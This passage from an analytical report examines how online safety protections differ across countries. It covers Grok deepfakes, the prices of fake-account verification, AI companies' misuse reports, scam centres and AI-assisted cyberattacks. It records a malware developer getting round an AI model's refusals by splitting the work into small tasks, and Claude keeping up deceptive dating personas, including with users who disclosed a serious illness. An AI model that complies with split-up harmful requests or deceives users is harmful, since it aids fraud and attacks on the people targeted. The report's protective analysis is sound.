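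A safeguard could instead depend on the victim's country, but X would need to identify the person in each picture and know where they live, which would be difficult and would itself invade their privacy. The worldwide editing rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's country, but it also stops people from editing pictures of themselves or of models who have agreed.

### Who decides where it is illegal

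X did not name the countries where it applied the geoblock, according to the Cyprus Mail, though TechSpot identified the UK as one of them. People elsewhere cannot easily tell whether their country is covered, which makes it hard for legislators to know whether a new law would change anything.

The law is also less clear than the announcement implies. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that legal definitions of AI-made intimate images and child abuse material differ between jurisdictions. Within the US, some states target making such images and others target distributing them, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). In 2025, Texas made it an offence to create intimate deepfakes without consent. New York lets victims seek a court order to make websites remove images, and a federal law requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours.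 A ban on distribution alone might not make it illegal to generate a picture, and a picture of someone in a bikini may not count as an intimate image.

X therefore had to make many legal judgements, and it has an interest in reading the laws narrowly. On 15 January the Associated Press generated images of people in bikinis from a free account in California. X may not have considered this illegal in California, or may not have finished introducing the geoblock there. The images may also have shown invented people, whom the limit does not cover.

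Geoblocking is a cheap way for a company to comply with a national law while keeping the feature, and the users who come for it, everywhere else. Platform staff told CDT that applying a major market's strictest rule worldwide can be simpler, but that probably appeals to a company only when the looser version brings in little money. A reasonable argument for geoblocks is that countries disagree about nudity, and few people would want the world's strictest obscenity law to apply to everyone. The argument is weaker for nonconsensual sexual images of real people, because the objection there is to the abuse, not the nudity.

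A geoblock tied to local law does not necessarily favour rich Western countries. Indonesia has strict laws against pornography, while much of the US probably has no law against generating a picture of a celebrity in swimwear, so a company following the letter of the law might protect Indonesians more than Americans. People get less protection in countries that have no suitable law, or have one that X judges not to apply.

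### Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines block Grok

Three governments in Southeast Asia acted most forcefully. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same the next day. Philippine authorities were preparing a block on 15 January, but by 21 January they had announced that access would return. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. In the US, Grok was still running "with limited government intervention" on 19 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

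Other governments took steps short of a block. On 2 January, before any of the blocks, India sent X a formal notice demanding that it take the content down and report what it had done within 72 hours. On 20 January, Brazil's government and federal prosecutors gave xAI 30 days to stop Grok from spreading fake sexualised content. Australia's online safety regulator was investigating by 7 January, but the examples involving children that it had reviewed did not meet the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material.

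The blocks on Grok by three governments are evidence against the assumption that non-Western states do less to make companies protect people. The company's protections were initially weak everywhere, but these three governments reacted faster than those with more elaborate online safety laws. *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement* (Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter, 2026) attributes many of the differences in governments' responses to national political concerns. Indonesia's communications minister justified the block as protecting women and children from fake pornography, but a government with broad powers to block websites can also use them against content that deserves protection.

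Part of the difference in speed comes from procedure. Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional notice and consider X's reply before it makes a final decision, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). To have a service blocked in the UK, it must also persuade a court that blocking is appropriate and proportionate. These steps protect companies and users from arbitrary decisions, but they take time, and in early January Grok was producing hundreds of thousands of images a day.

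A country can pressure a company by blocking its whole service, even without a large regulator or a special law on AI images, because the company loses all its users there until it makes an acceptable offer. How well this works depends on how much the company wants those users. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have more than 400 million people between them. Laos could block Grok just as quickly, but xAI would have much less to lose. Taiwan instead pressured Meta with fines for each ad, which could exceed what the company earned there.

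Blocks also stop the people they protect from using Grok for ordinary tasks, as when an Indonesian student can no longer use it for homework. Blocking Grok in Indonesia has the same main weakness as the geoblock, because it does not stop someone in another country from making a sexualised image of an Indonesian woman.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after 12 days, once X had introduced additional safety measures. The Philippines agreed to restore access after xAI pledged to remove the image-manipulation tools that had caused concern. As worded, this pledge went further than X's announcement of 14 January. If xAI kept it only in the Philippines, people there would have had a safeguard that Americans lacked.

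It is hard to tell how much the blocks achieved. X announced the editing rule and the geoblock four days after Indonesia's block, so the block may have prompted them. But Ofcom had opened its case two days before X's announcement, the Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents on Grok, and California announced an investigation the same day. X might have acted without any blocks. The blocks probably helped most the governments that a company could otherwise have ignored, by bringing it into direct negotiations with them.

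### The cases by December 2026

Eleven months later, neither the British nor the EU investigation had produced a decision on Grok. In October 2026, Ofcom narrowed its case to whether X had protected people in the UK from illegal content. It had found that accounts that had not passed an age check could see pornography on X under certain conditions, but X fixed this problem, which was unrelated to Grok.

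The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, as the DSA requires. It is also examining X's use of Grok to choose which posts users see, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026). Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, although it was built into the platform. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission disagrees, platforms could leave an AI tool out of their assessments by treating it as a separate service.

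Data protection regulators in Ireland and the UK have also opened investigations into whether the companies processed people's personal data lawfully, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Because these cases concern the rights of the person pictured, they could in principle protect a victim regardless of the user's country.

Canada shows the limits of that approach when the regulator has few powers. On 11 June the Office of the Privacy Commissioner found that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by making sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. The companies had argued that users, not they, were responsible for the content. The commissioner replied that the companies had built, hosted and commercially offered the tool. The commissioner also criticised them for taking over ten days to introduce technical limits after starting a crisis protocol on 28 December.

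The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards worked. The companies refused but agreed to other recommendations, including annual independent audits. X said that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", without giving the starting number, and xAI offered no figures for its app and website. The commissioner concluded that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked and left the complaint unresolved. Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access months earlier, and the commissioner's doubts suggest that the two countries had little proof that the new measures worked.

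The Privacy Commissioner of Canada cannot fine a company or order it to comply, and asked for both powers in the office's announcement of the findings. Canada therefore had less leverage than Malaysia to make Grok stop.

A WIRED investigation in June found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI then removed the links that WIRED had found. Platforms handled reported posts the same way long before AI, and this approach relies on outsiders to find the content.

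On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia used their consumer protection laws to sue Musk's companies, including X and the rocket company SpaceX, which has owned both X and xAI since February. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reported that Virginia accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards to attract users to Grok and marketing a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. The courts have not ruled on these claims.

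In its reply, the company said that "protecting children is non-negotiable" and that it had promptly tightened protections, according to Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. It said people who made such images had deliberately broken its terms and worked to get around its safeguards. The evidence from January does not fit this account well, because direct requests often worked and the first limits took more than ten days. Dupré also notes that the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse found more than 90 percent of xAI's reports unusable because they lacked key information. This is hard to reconcile with blaming users, because such reports rarely help the police find them.

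### Whether the geoblock moved abuse to other countries

The geoblock is clear evidence of unequal protection, because it is designed to stop a request in one country that X may fulfil in another. Whether abuse moved as a result has not been measured. A test would need the number of requests from each country before and after 14 January, and those figures do not appear to be public. X should be able to produce them, because it has to estimate where users are to apply the block.

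The outside estimates count images but do not record where the requests came from. The closest substitute is language. Bouchaud found that most posts mentioning @Grok were in English, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese. English is a poor guide to location, but Turkish and Japanese requests probably come mostly from Turkey and Japan, so a researcher could track them through January. But X has not said which countries it geoblocked, so a researcher does not know whether Turkey is the target, the place where abuse might go, or the control, and cannot calculate a displacement quotient.

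Even the right data would be difficult to interpret, because X introduced three limits within a week. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half at the end of December to less than 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. X announced the geoblock late on the 14th, after most of the fall, so the restriction to paying users and the earlier safeguards on the @Grok account are more likely explanations. Public attention was also changing quickly, which makes it hard to say how many requests there would have been without any limits.

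The only country-level figure to emerge came from X, which told the Canadian commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing sexual images of children or non-consensual intimate images, after reports from users in Canada. Given the millions of images worldwide, that count reflects how few people reported posts, and how many of those reports X accepted, more than how much abuse Canadians experienced. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce such a count for its app and website.

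Misuse may move between countries less here than it did with Taiwan's scam ads, because Meta's software rerouted those ads automatically, while nothing sends a request Grok refuses in London to another country. The user has to give up, disguise their location or find another tool. The easiest option would have been to switch to Grok's own website, which was less restricted than X in mid-January. A count of images on X would miss this displacement to a different method.

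*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) makes that kind of movement plausible. According to its title, sexual deepfakes persisted after new rules and platform changes, which may be because people found other tools and sites or because the changes had little effect on them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found that Grok also kept producing nonconsensual intimate images throughout the period it covered.

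Outside researchers would need access to X to study this further. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, tried to study AI-made sexual images on the platform, including posts advertising tools that undress people in photos. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the research.

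## The price of a fake account in each country

Banning a scammer's account protects people only if the scammer cannot cheaply open another. Most online services try to prevent this by texting a code to a phone number when someone signs up. But businesses around the world hold thousands of SIM cards, the chips that connect phones to a mobile network, and sell the use of their numbers to people who want to pass the check. Platforms generally accept foreign numbers, so if one country lets anyone collect SIM cards in bulk, scammers can use its numbers to open accounts that target people in all the others.

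Influence campaigns also need many accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* cites a network of 1,140 X accounts that used generative AI to run automated conversations. Because AI has made it cheap to write a different, plausible post for each account, the accounts themselves probably make up a growing share of a campaign's cost.

### How the Cambridge index works

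The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the daily price of one text-message verification in 197 countries and for more than 500 services, including social media, dating apps, ride-hailing apps and cryptocurrency exchanges. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) introduced the index. The paper's analysis covers the year to late July 2025.

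The researchers found seventeen vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. For the index, they wanted vendors that publish price and stock and sell verifications of comparable quality. COTSI's *Methodology* says they selected five, while the university says the index uses four at a time and keeps others in reserve. Three of the top ten vendors drew most of their visitors from Russia, two from China, and the others from the US, Indonesia, Nigeria, Belarus and Vietnam. The buyers are therefore spread across many countries and need not live where the phone numbers come from.

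The average price is weighted by the number of verifications in stock at each price. If vendors list 90,000 verifications at 5 cents and 10,000 at a dollar, the average is 14.5 cents. If the expensive ones sell out, the average falls to 5 cents even though no vendor has changed a price. A daily change in a country's average may therefore reflect a change in stock rather than in prices.

The listed price also understates the cost of a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one big provider and over 90 percent with another, largely because platforms now block many of the cheap virtual numbers. If vendors charged for failures, a 10-cent verification with a 21 percent success rate would cost 48 cents per verified account. Even after verification, the platform may soon ban the account.

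The index also does not count fake accounts. A low price can mean that phone numbers are easy to get or that few people want them. Dek, one of the index's creators, said that state-backed operations often rely on their own closed infrastructure, which would not show up in public price lists. Stock figures can also mislead, because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of services. Malaysians Must Know the Truth's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025), a repost of an article by the news site Malaysiakini, reported that vendors offered more than 1.7 million verifications with Malaysian numbers. If the vendors listed every number for 500 services, they would need only about 3,400 SIM cards to offer that many.

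### Cheap in Britain, expensive in Turkey

The university and The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* give these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Turkey | $2.54 |
| Malta | $2.18 |
| Germany | $0.63 |
| US | $0.26 |
| UK | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

These prices do not follow wealth or region. UK numbers cost almost as little as Russian ones, and Turkish numbers cost about 25 times as much as UK ones. Indonesian numbers were also among the cheapest, at 10 cents or less, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

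SIM costs and identity rules explain much of the difference. Japan's SIM cards are expensive and buyers must prove that they live there, while Australia requires photo identification. Turkey's cards are cheap, but registration is complicated and links the number to a passport. This suggests that strict registration can make fake accounts more expensive even where SIM cards are cheap.

Identity rules for SIM cards do not always make fake accounts expensive. Malaysia requires proof of identity for every SIM card and has limited how many prepaid cards a person can hold since 2017, yet a verification with a Malaysian number averaged only $0.40 in December 2025. The government planned to tighten the limit in early 2026 to two prepaid cards per operator for citizens. With 12 operators, each citizen could still hold 24 cards, so about 140 people could legally register the 3,400 cards in the calculation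 above.

High prices for fake accounts registered in a country also do little to protect its people on most platforms. Someone who wants to deceive Japanese Facebook users can open accounts with British numbers, because Facebook does not normally show other users where an account was registered. Weak SIM rules in one country, such as the UK, can therefore harm people in another.

### Prices by platform

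Prices also vary widely between services, as a comparison of the worldwide averages for the year to July 2025 with the prices for Malaysian numbers that December shows:

| Service | World average | With a Malaysian number |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 | $0.18 |
| X | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $0.13 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $0.66 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $1.42 |

At the world average, phone checks for the 1,140 accounts on X would have cost about $114. COTSI cites a 2022 study that found ten euros could buy 10,000 fake likes. At that rate, an 8-cent Facebook account would earn back its price from about 70 likes.

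WhatsApp and Telegram are the exceptions. Reuters found that verifying a WhatsApp account with a US number cost about $3, compared with 8 cents for X. That 37-fold gap within one country is close to the 49-fold gap between Japanese and British numbers. Jon Roozenbeek, the study's senior author, told Reuters that messaging apps may cost more because they vet accounts more strictly, and called X "quite lax compared to others". WhatsApp said it uses "technical and behavioral signals" to screen users. Demand is another possible reason, since posing as a local on WhatsApp requires a local number. Either way, a platform's own checks can make American numbers expensive to misuse without any change in US SIM rules.

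The index also covers OpenAI, which it groups with cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, but the university's announcement gives no price for OpenAI accounts. The price matters because someone banned by an AI company needs a new account to continue, unless they buy resold access to its models. If OpenAI accounts cost about as much as those on many other services, which average 8 to 12 cents, the phone check would barely slow anyone down, and the company would have to rely on other signals to recognise a banned user who returns.

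### Prices before national elections

Dek and colleagues looked for signs of influence campaigns in the price of verifying fake accounts on eight social media and messaging platforms. They examined the 30 days before 61 national elections between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Prices for the country holding the election rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp. They found no such rise on the other six platforms, which included Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok.

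The researchers think this reflects whether other users can see where an account comes from. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign that wants to look Romanian has to buy Romanian numbers. On Facebook, Roozenbeek said, most people would not notice that an account commenting on a US election had been registered in Russia. Buyers of Facebook accounts can therefore use the cheapest numbers from any country, so an election need not affect the price of numbers in the country holding it.

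Prices rose on WhatsApp and Telegram, the two platforms that display users' phone numbers, so the rises are unlikely to be random. Demand from covert campaigns is one possible cause, but there are others. The platforms may have tightened their checks before elections, making working verifications scarcer. Domestic parties and marketing firms may have bought numbers for mass messaging, which may be illegal but is not a foreign influence operation. Vendors could also have raised prices because they expected more customers.

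More demand and less supply would both raise the price and shrink the stock, so telling them apart requires sales figures, which only the vendors have. The lack of a price rise on Facebook is also weak evidence that campaigns avoided it. The university notes that Facebook's wide reach keeps demand high, and in a steady market with large stocks, vendors could sell thousands of extra accounts without a visible change in price.

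The price increases were also small in absolute terms. A 15 percent rise in WhatsApp's average price is about 15 cents, so a campaign buying 1,000 accounts would have paid roughly $150 more, too little to deter a funded political campaign.

The election result is relevant to displacement because it suggests buyers choose a number's country to suit their purpose. It does not show that strict rules in one country pushed buyers to another, since the researchers compared prices ahead of elections, not before and after a change in SIM rules.

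### What happens when a country tightens its SIM rules

On platforms that hide where an account was registered, a rule that makes one country's phone numbers expensive should lead buyers to switch to the next cheapest country's. If the price of British numbers rose from 10 cents to $3, for example, buyers could use Indonesian numbers for about 10 cents. Daily prices could show this shift, and there have been recent changes in several countries to study.

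Russia had the sharpest cut in supply. A new law banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, although vendors operating from Russia still sold other countries' numbers. This quickly removed one of the cheapest sources from the market. If buyers switched to other countries' numbers, the prices of other cheap numbers should have risen soon afterwards relative to numbers too expensive for those buyers.

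But a second change soon complicated the comparison. In October 2025, the Russian authorities told mobile operators to block the texts and calls that new users need to join Telegram and WhatsApp, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian telecom operators block new users from registering with Telegram and WhatsApp* (2025), which relayed a report by a Russian technology site. That site still received Telegram's code on two of the three SIM cards it tested. heise online's *Russia blocks 2-factor SMS for Telegram and WhatsApp* reported that Russia was also limiting how many SIM cards each person could own. These restrictions would have given ordinary Russians who wanted to join Telegram a reason to buy foreign numbers, which could have raised prices elsewhere even if no misuse had moved.

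The weighted displacement quotient could also mislead if applied to vendors' stock. If buyers switched from Russian to Indonesian numbers, they would first use up the Indonesian stock, so stock would fall in both countries. The quotient would then be positive, indicating a diffusion of benefits, even though displacement had occurred. Once vendors restocked, it could turn negative. Prices avoid some of this problem, but they do not measure how many accounts moved.

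The Cambridge team does not appear to have published an analysis of either Russian change. Its 2026 research page describes work on models that predict inauthentic activity. In September 2026 the European Research Council awarded Roozenbeek a grant for further research on the manipulation economy, according to Trinity Hall, a Cambridge college.

The UK could provide another test. Parliament banned SIM farms, devices that hold many SIM cards at once, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The university's announcement says the UK became the first European country to pass such a law in April 2025, but the ban was then only a proposal. The government had said the ban would start six months after the bill became law, with unlimited fines in England and Wales and fines of £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland for possessing or supplying SIM farms without a legitimate reason. The Home Office published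 guidance for police and the public, *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026), in July 2026. The 10-cent price is therefore from before the ban, and a comparison should start from when the offences took effect, not from April 2025.

If British numbers become more expensive now, the ban, Ofcom and the police could each be responsible. Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators* reported that in July 2026 Ofcom told operators to limit the volume of texts from pay-as-you-go SIM cards. This should hinder mass scam texts but probably not verification, because a card that only receives codes does not need to send many messages. Telecompaper's *Ofcom fines telecoms provider over GBP 400,000 for number misuse* describes a provider that left about 366,000 phone numbers open to misuse for more than two years and was fined £437,500, or about £1.20 per number. In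 November 2026, *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reported that a trial of intelligence sharing between the operator and the National Crime Agency had helped to find and disrupt criminal SIM farms.

### Who pays for stricter rules

Identity checks on SIM cards also make it harder for dissidents and others who have done nothing wrong to use a phone anonymously, and they can exclude people without papers. One vendor told Reuters that its customers include testers, marketers and people protecting their personal data. Roozenbeek disputes that the companies exist to serve such customers, but Dek and colleagues still recommend stricter registration only if it does not sacrifice too much privacy.

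The burden can also fall more heavily on honest users than on vendors, because vendors can spread the price of one phone number over several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz et al., 2026) considers a number that costs K and supports m accounts, each with other costs of c. An account with its own number costs K + c, while one that shares a number costs as little as K/m + c. With K = $2, c = $0.10 and m = 5, the costs are $2.10 and $0.50, so assuming a separate number for each account would overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of 4.2. The paper used published prices for phone verification and found that such estimates were too high by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

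If a new rule doubled the cost of a phone number to $4, a person with one account would pay $2 more, while an attacker would pay 40 cents more per account. Limiting each number to one account would instead raise the attacker's cost per account from $0.50 to $2.10, at no cost to the honest user. But the limit would inconvenience families who share a phone, which is probably more common in poorer countries. Each platform can check only its own accounts, so a vendor could still use the same number once on each of hundreds of services.

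Dek and colleagues also want platforms to show where an account was registered, as X began to do in late 2025. This might work because, judging by the election result, campaigns seem to pay for local numbers when users can see the difference. Such labels would make strict SIM rules more useful to the countries that have them, because someone posing as a Japanese voter would need a Japanese number, which costs nearly $5. But many vendors already sell ways around the labels, and labels do little against scams that don't depend on looking local.

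## Misuse reports from AI companies, scam centres and cyberattacks

AI companies ban accounts too, sometimes before any harm reaches the public. A social media platform usually discovers a propaganda campaign once its posts are circulating, but the company whose model writes the posts may see the plan, the list of targets and the first drafts. Reports on such cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the main public evidence of where people who misuse AI operate and whom they target, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the companies protect each country.

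### How AI companies look for misuse

Anthropic's monitoring starts with classifiers, which are versions of its own Claude models. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), each classifier looks for a particular kind of violation, and several can run at once during a conversation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also describes leads from enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve detection.

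The investigators matter because misuse can look harmless in a single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps for American users and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Each exchange read like ordinary role play, so the fraud was visible only across the whole network. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into small tasks.

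Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The rise could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection of fake accounts. The totals also include people banned only for using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Users appealed about 3.5 percent of the bans in both periods, but the share of appealed bans that Anthropic reversed rose from 3.3 to 10.6 percent, so wrongful bans may have become more common.

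Investigators examine only a tiny share of these accounts closely. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. That number is less than 0.06 percent of the accounts Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 alone.

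### Where the operators worked and whom they targeted

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), a study of government-backed hackers who used its Gemini model, came closest to a count by country. It found more than 20 groups backed by China, more than 10 by Iran, nine by North Korea and three by Russia. The study covered only groups Google already tracked, so it could not identify a country whose hackers nobody was following. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) attributed four of its ten cases to people probably working from China, and linked others to Cambodia, the Philippines, Russia and Iran.

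The sample below comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report and three OpenAI publications: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of Korean-language hackers.

| Operation | Operators worked from | Main targets | Languages reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments against US data centres | China | Americans, and Chinese people abroad | Chinese, English | OpenAI |
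| Comments and cartoons about US tariffs | China | Americans, Taiwanese and others | Chinese, English, Italian, Japanese | OpenAI |
| Fake dating agency | Cambodia | Young men in Indonesia | Not given | OpenAI |
| Malware and phishing | Not given | Possibly South Korean diplomatic missions | Korean | OpenAI |
| Election manipulation platform | Turkey | Malaysian voters | Not given | Anthropic |
| About 70 fake news sites | France | The US, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo | About 20 | Anthropic |
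| Pro-Russian radio and online news | Central African Republic | People in the same country | Not given | Anthropic |
| Invented news for video streams | Bangladesh | Rural Bangladeshis | Bengali | Anthropic |
| Posts imitating public support | Kenya | Kenyans | Not given | Anthropic |
| State propaganda | Iran | Iranians and foreign audiences | Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish, English | Anthropic |

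Operators and targets were often in different countries. A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build an election platform that profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. Malaysians depended on Anthropic to notice this, and its ban on the company helped to protect them.

Most of the influence campaigns reached few real people, and Anthropic found no sign that the Malaysian accounts spread beyond their own network. Operators who already controlled a broadcaster had the widest audiences. One was the Russian speaker in Bangui who supplied a local radio station with material every day.

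AI also weakens the protection people once had because few foreigners knew their language. Anthropic found that an operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghurs in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false stories in Bengali, written so that "even village people understand."

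### Why a list of cases cannot show where monitoring is weak

No AI company appears to publish figures for monitoring staff, flags or bans by country or language. The DSA requires staffing figures only from the largest platforms, and Anthropic calculated that Claude's EU audience was "well below" the threshold. Anthropic does file the general transparency report that the law requires, but any figures by country in it would cover only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA.

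The published cases cannot fill this gap because, like platforms' moderation figures, they include only the misuse that the company detected. Suppose that 100 scam groups use a chatbot in Chinese and another 100 use it in Amharic, and that the company detects 60 percent of the first and 10 percent of the second. Its records would show 60 Chinese cases and 10 Amharic ones. Misuse would look more common in Chinese, although it was equally common in both languages and Amharic speakers were getting much less protection. The same counts would appear if detection were equally good in both languages and six times as many groups used Chinese.

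Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel. It would probably leave out a routine scam in Khmer, which might be better evidence of everyday protection.

The September report contains one hint of uneven monitoring. Anthropic said it found two of the report's nine influence operations through outside tips, and these were the only two run from Africa. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner alerted Anthropic to the operator in Bangui, and OpenAI alerted it to the one in Kenya. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason to ask how much African misuse Anthropic's own systems would have found without tips.

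Even an official table of bans by country could mislead. The Chinese AI company Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, and most of them appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, so the table would have made those countries look like centres of abuse. Criminals who use stolen access also look like the customer they stole it from. A company could compare its monitoring across languages by having testers attempt the same mock scam in each one and counting how often its systems detected it.

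### Scam centres that spread under police pressure

Much online fraud comes from scam centres, guarded compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal groups make workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. *Inflection Point*, the office's April 2025 report, described groups spreading to Africa, South America and the Pacific as raids in Southeast Asia increased. Nigerian police had arrested East and Southeast Asian nationals in scam raids, and Zambia and Angola had broken up Asian-led operations. In Peru, police had rescued more than 40 Malaysians whom a Taiwan-based gang had forced to commit fraud.

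The pressure behind these moves came from police and governments, not from platforms' rules. Benedikt Hofmann, then the UN office's acting regional representative, attributed the moves to "natural expansion" by a growing industry looking for new places to do business, and to "a hedging strategy against future risks" in case raids in Southeast Asia intensified. Only the second explanation describes displacement, and even then a group might open a branch in Africa without closing anything in Myanmar.

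The evidence that scam centres moved is stronger than a comparison of countries at one moment would be, because police found people from the same region, and sometimes the same groups, running the same kind of fraud elsewhere. But police raids find only the centres that police look for. Nobody has counted the centres in each country before and after a crackdown, so it is unknown how much of the spread policing caused.

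A scam centre can also move without changing its victims. Meta's software sent Taiwan's blocked scam ads to users in other countries, but a gang that moves from Myanmar to Nigeria can keep messaging the same people in the US or China. The new host country gets the trafficking and corruption, and its own residents may become targets too.

In 2025, OpenAI banned accounts for what was probably a task scam from Cambodia. Task scams lure people with easy online jobs. OpenAI's October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a scam network, apparently also in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing work more efficient and accurate. A fake dating agency aimed at Indonesians, which OpenAI reported in February 2026, used both people who typed requests into ChatGPT and an automated chatbot, a combination OpenAI considered unusual.

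On the Chinese dating apps that Anthropic found, three out of four profiles were AI personas, and the studio paid real people mainly for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls. If scam groups worked this way, they would need fewer captive workers and could move more easily, so raiding compounds would do less to stop them.

Police pressure continued in January 2026, when Cambodia arrested Chen Zhi, the chairman of the conglomerate Prince Group, and sent Chen to China. The US had charged Chen three months earlier with running scam compounds that used forced labour, which the company denied. Hundreds of Indonesians who had left scam centres then went to their embassy in Phnom Penh for help getting home. Workers going home doesn't show that the scams have moved to another country. It will probably take years of investigations to find out whether the owners open new centres elsewhere.

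Official statistics could miss a shift of scams towards poorer countries. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (Houtti, G and Walker, 2024) covered 8,369 people in 12 countries, including Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico and Sweden. People in less affluent countries lost money to scams more often and were less likely to know how to report one. This is good evidence of unequal harm, but a single survey cannot show whether the inequality was increasing.

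### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The agency considered the attacks familiar but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

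Japan has the clearest numbers. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, October would have had about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring rate. Many of the breaches probably involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

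Attacks rose in several countries at once, which suggests growth rather than displacement. If a fixed number of attackers had moved from Britain to Japan, attacks in Britain would have fallen. Movement could explain both increases only if attacks fell somewhere else by at least as much, and no country has reported such a drop. There was also no obvious change in enforcement that September that could have pushed attackers into both countries.

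Cheaper attacks are a simpler explanation. Anthropic argues that AI cuts the labour an attack requires while leaving the possible gains about the same, so targets that were once barely worth the trouble become profitable. Suppose breaking into a small company earns an attacker $500 on average. If the work costs $2,000 in skilled labour, nobody attempts it, but if an AI agent does most of it for $100, thousands of such companies become worth attacking. Small countries have many organisations of this kind, so misuse there could rise steeply even if no attacker left a larger market.

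The British agency described a rise without giving a number, and Japan's regulator counts reports rather than attacks. Anthropic describes one breach of a software provider that exposed data from about 200 of the provider's customers. A similar breach at a provider in Japan could produce many reports from one attack.

Growth and displacement can also happen together. If every country sees more attacks, those with the weakest defences may still see the largest increase because attackers avoid the others. The figures from Britain and Japan are too different to test this.

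### Excluded countries, resold access and open-weight models

The British agency did find signs that attackers were getting around AI companies' safeguards by using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones.

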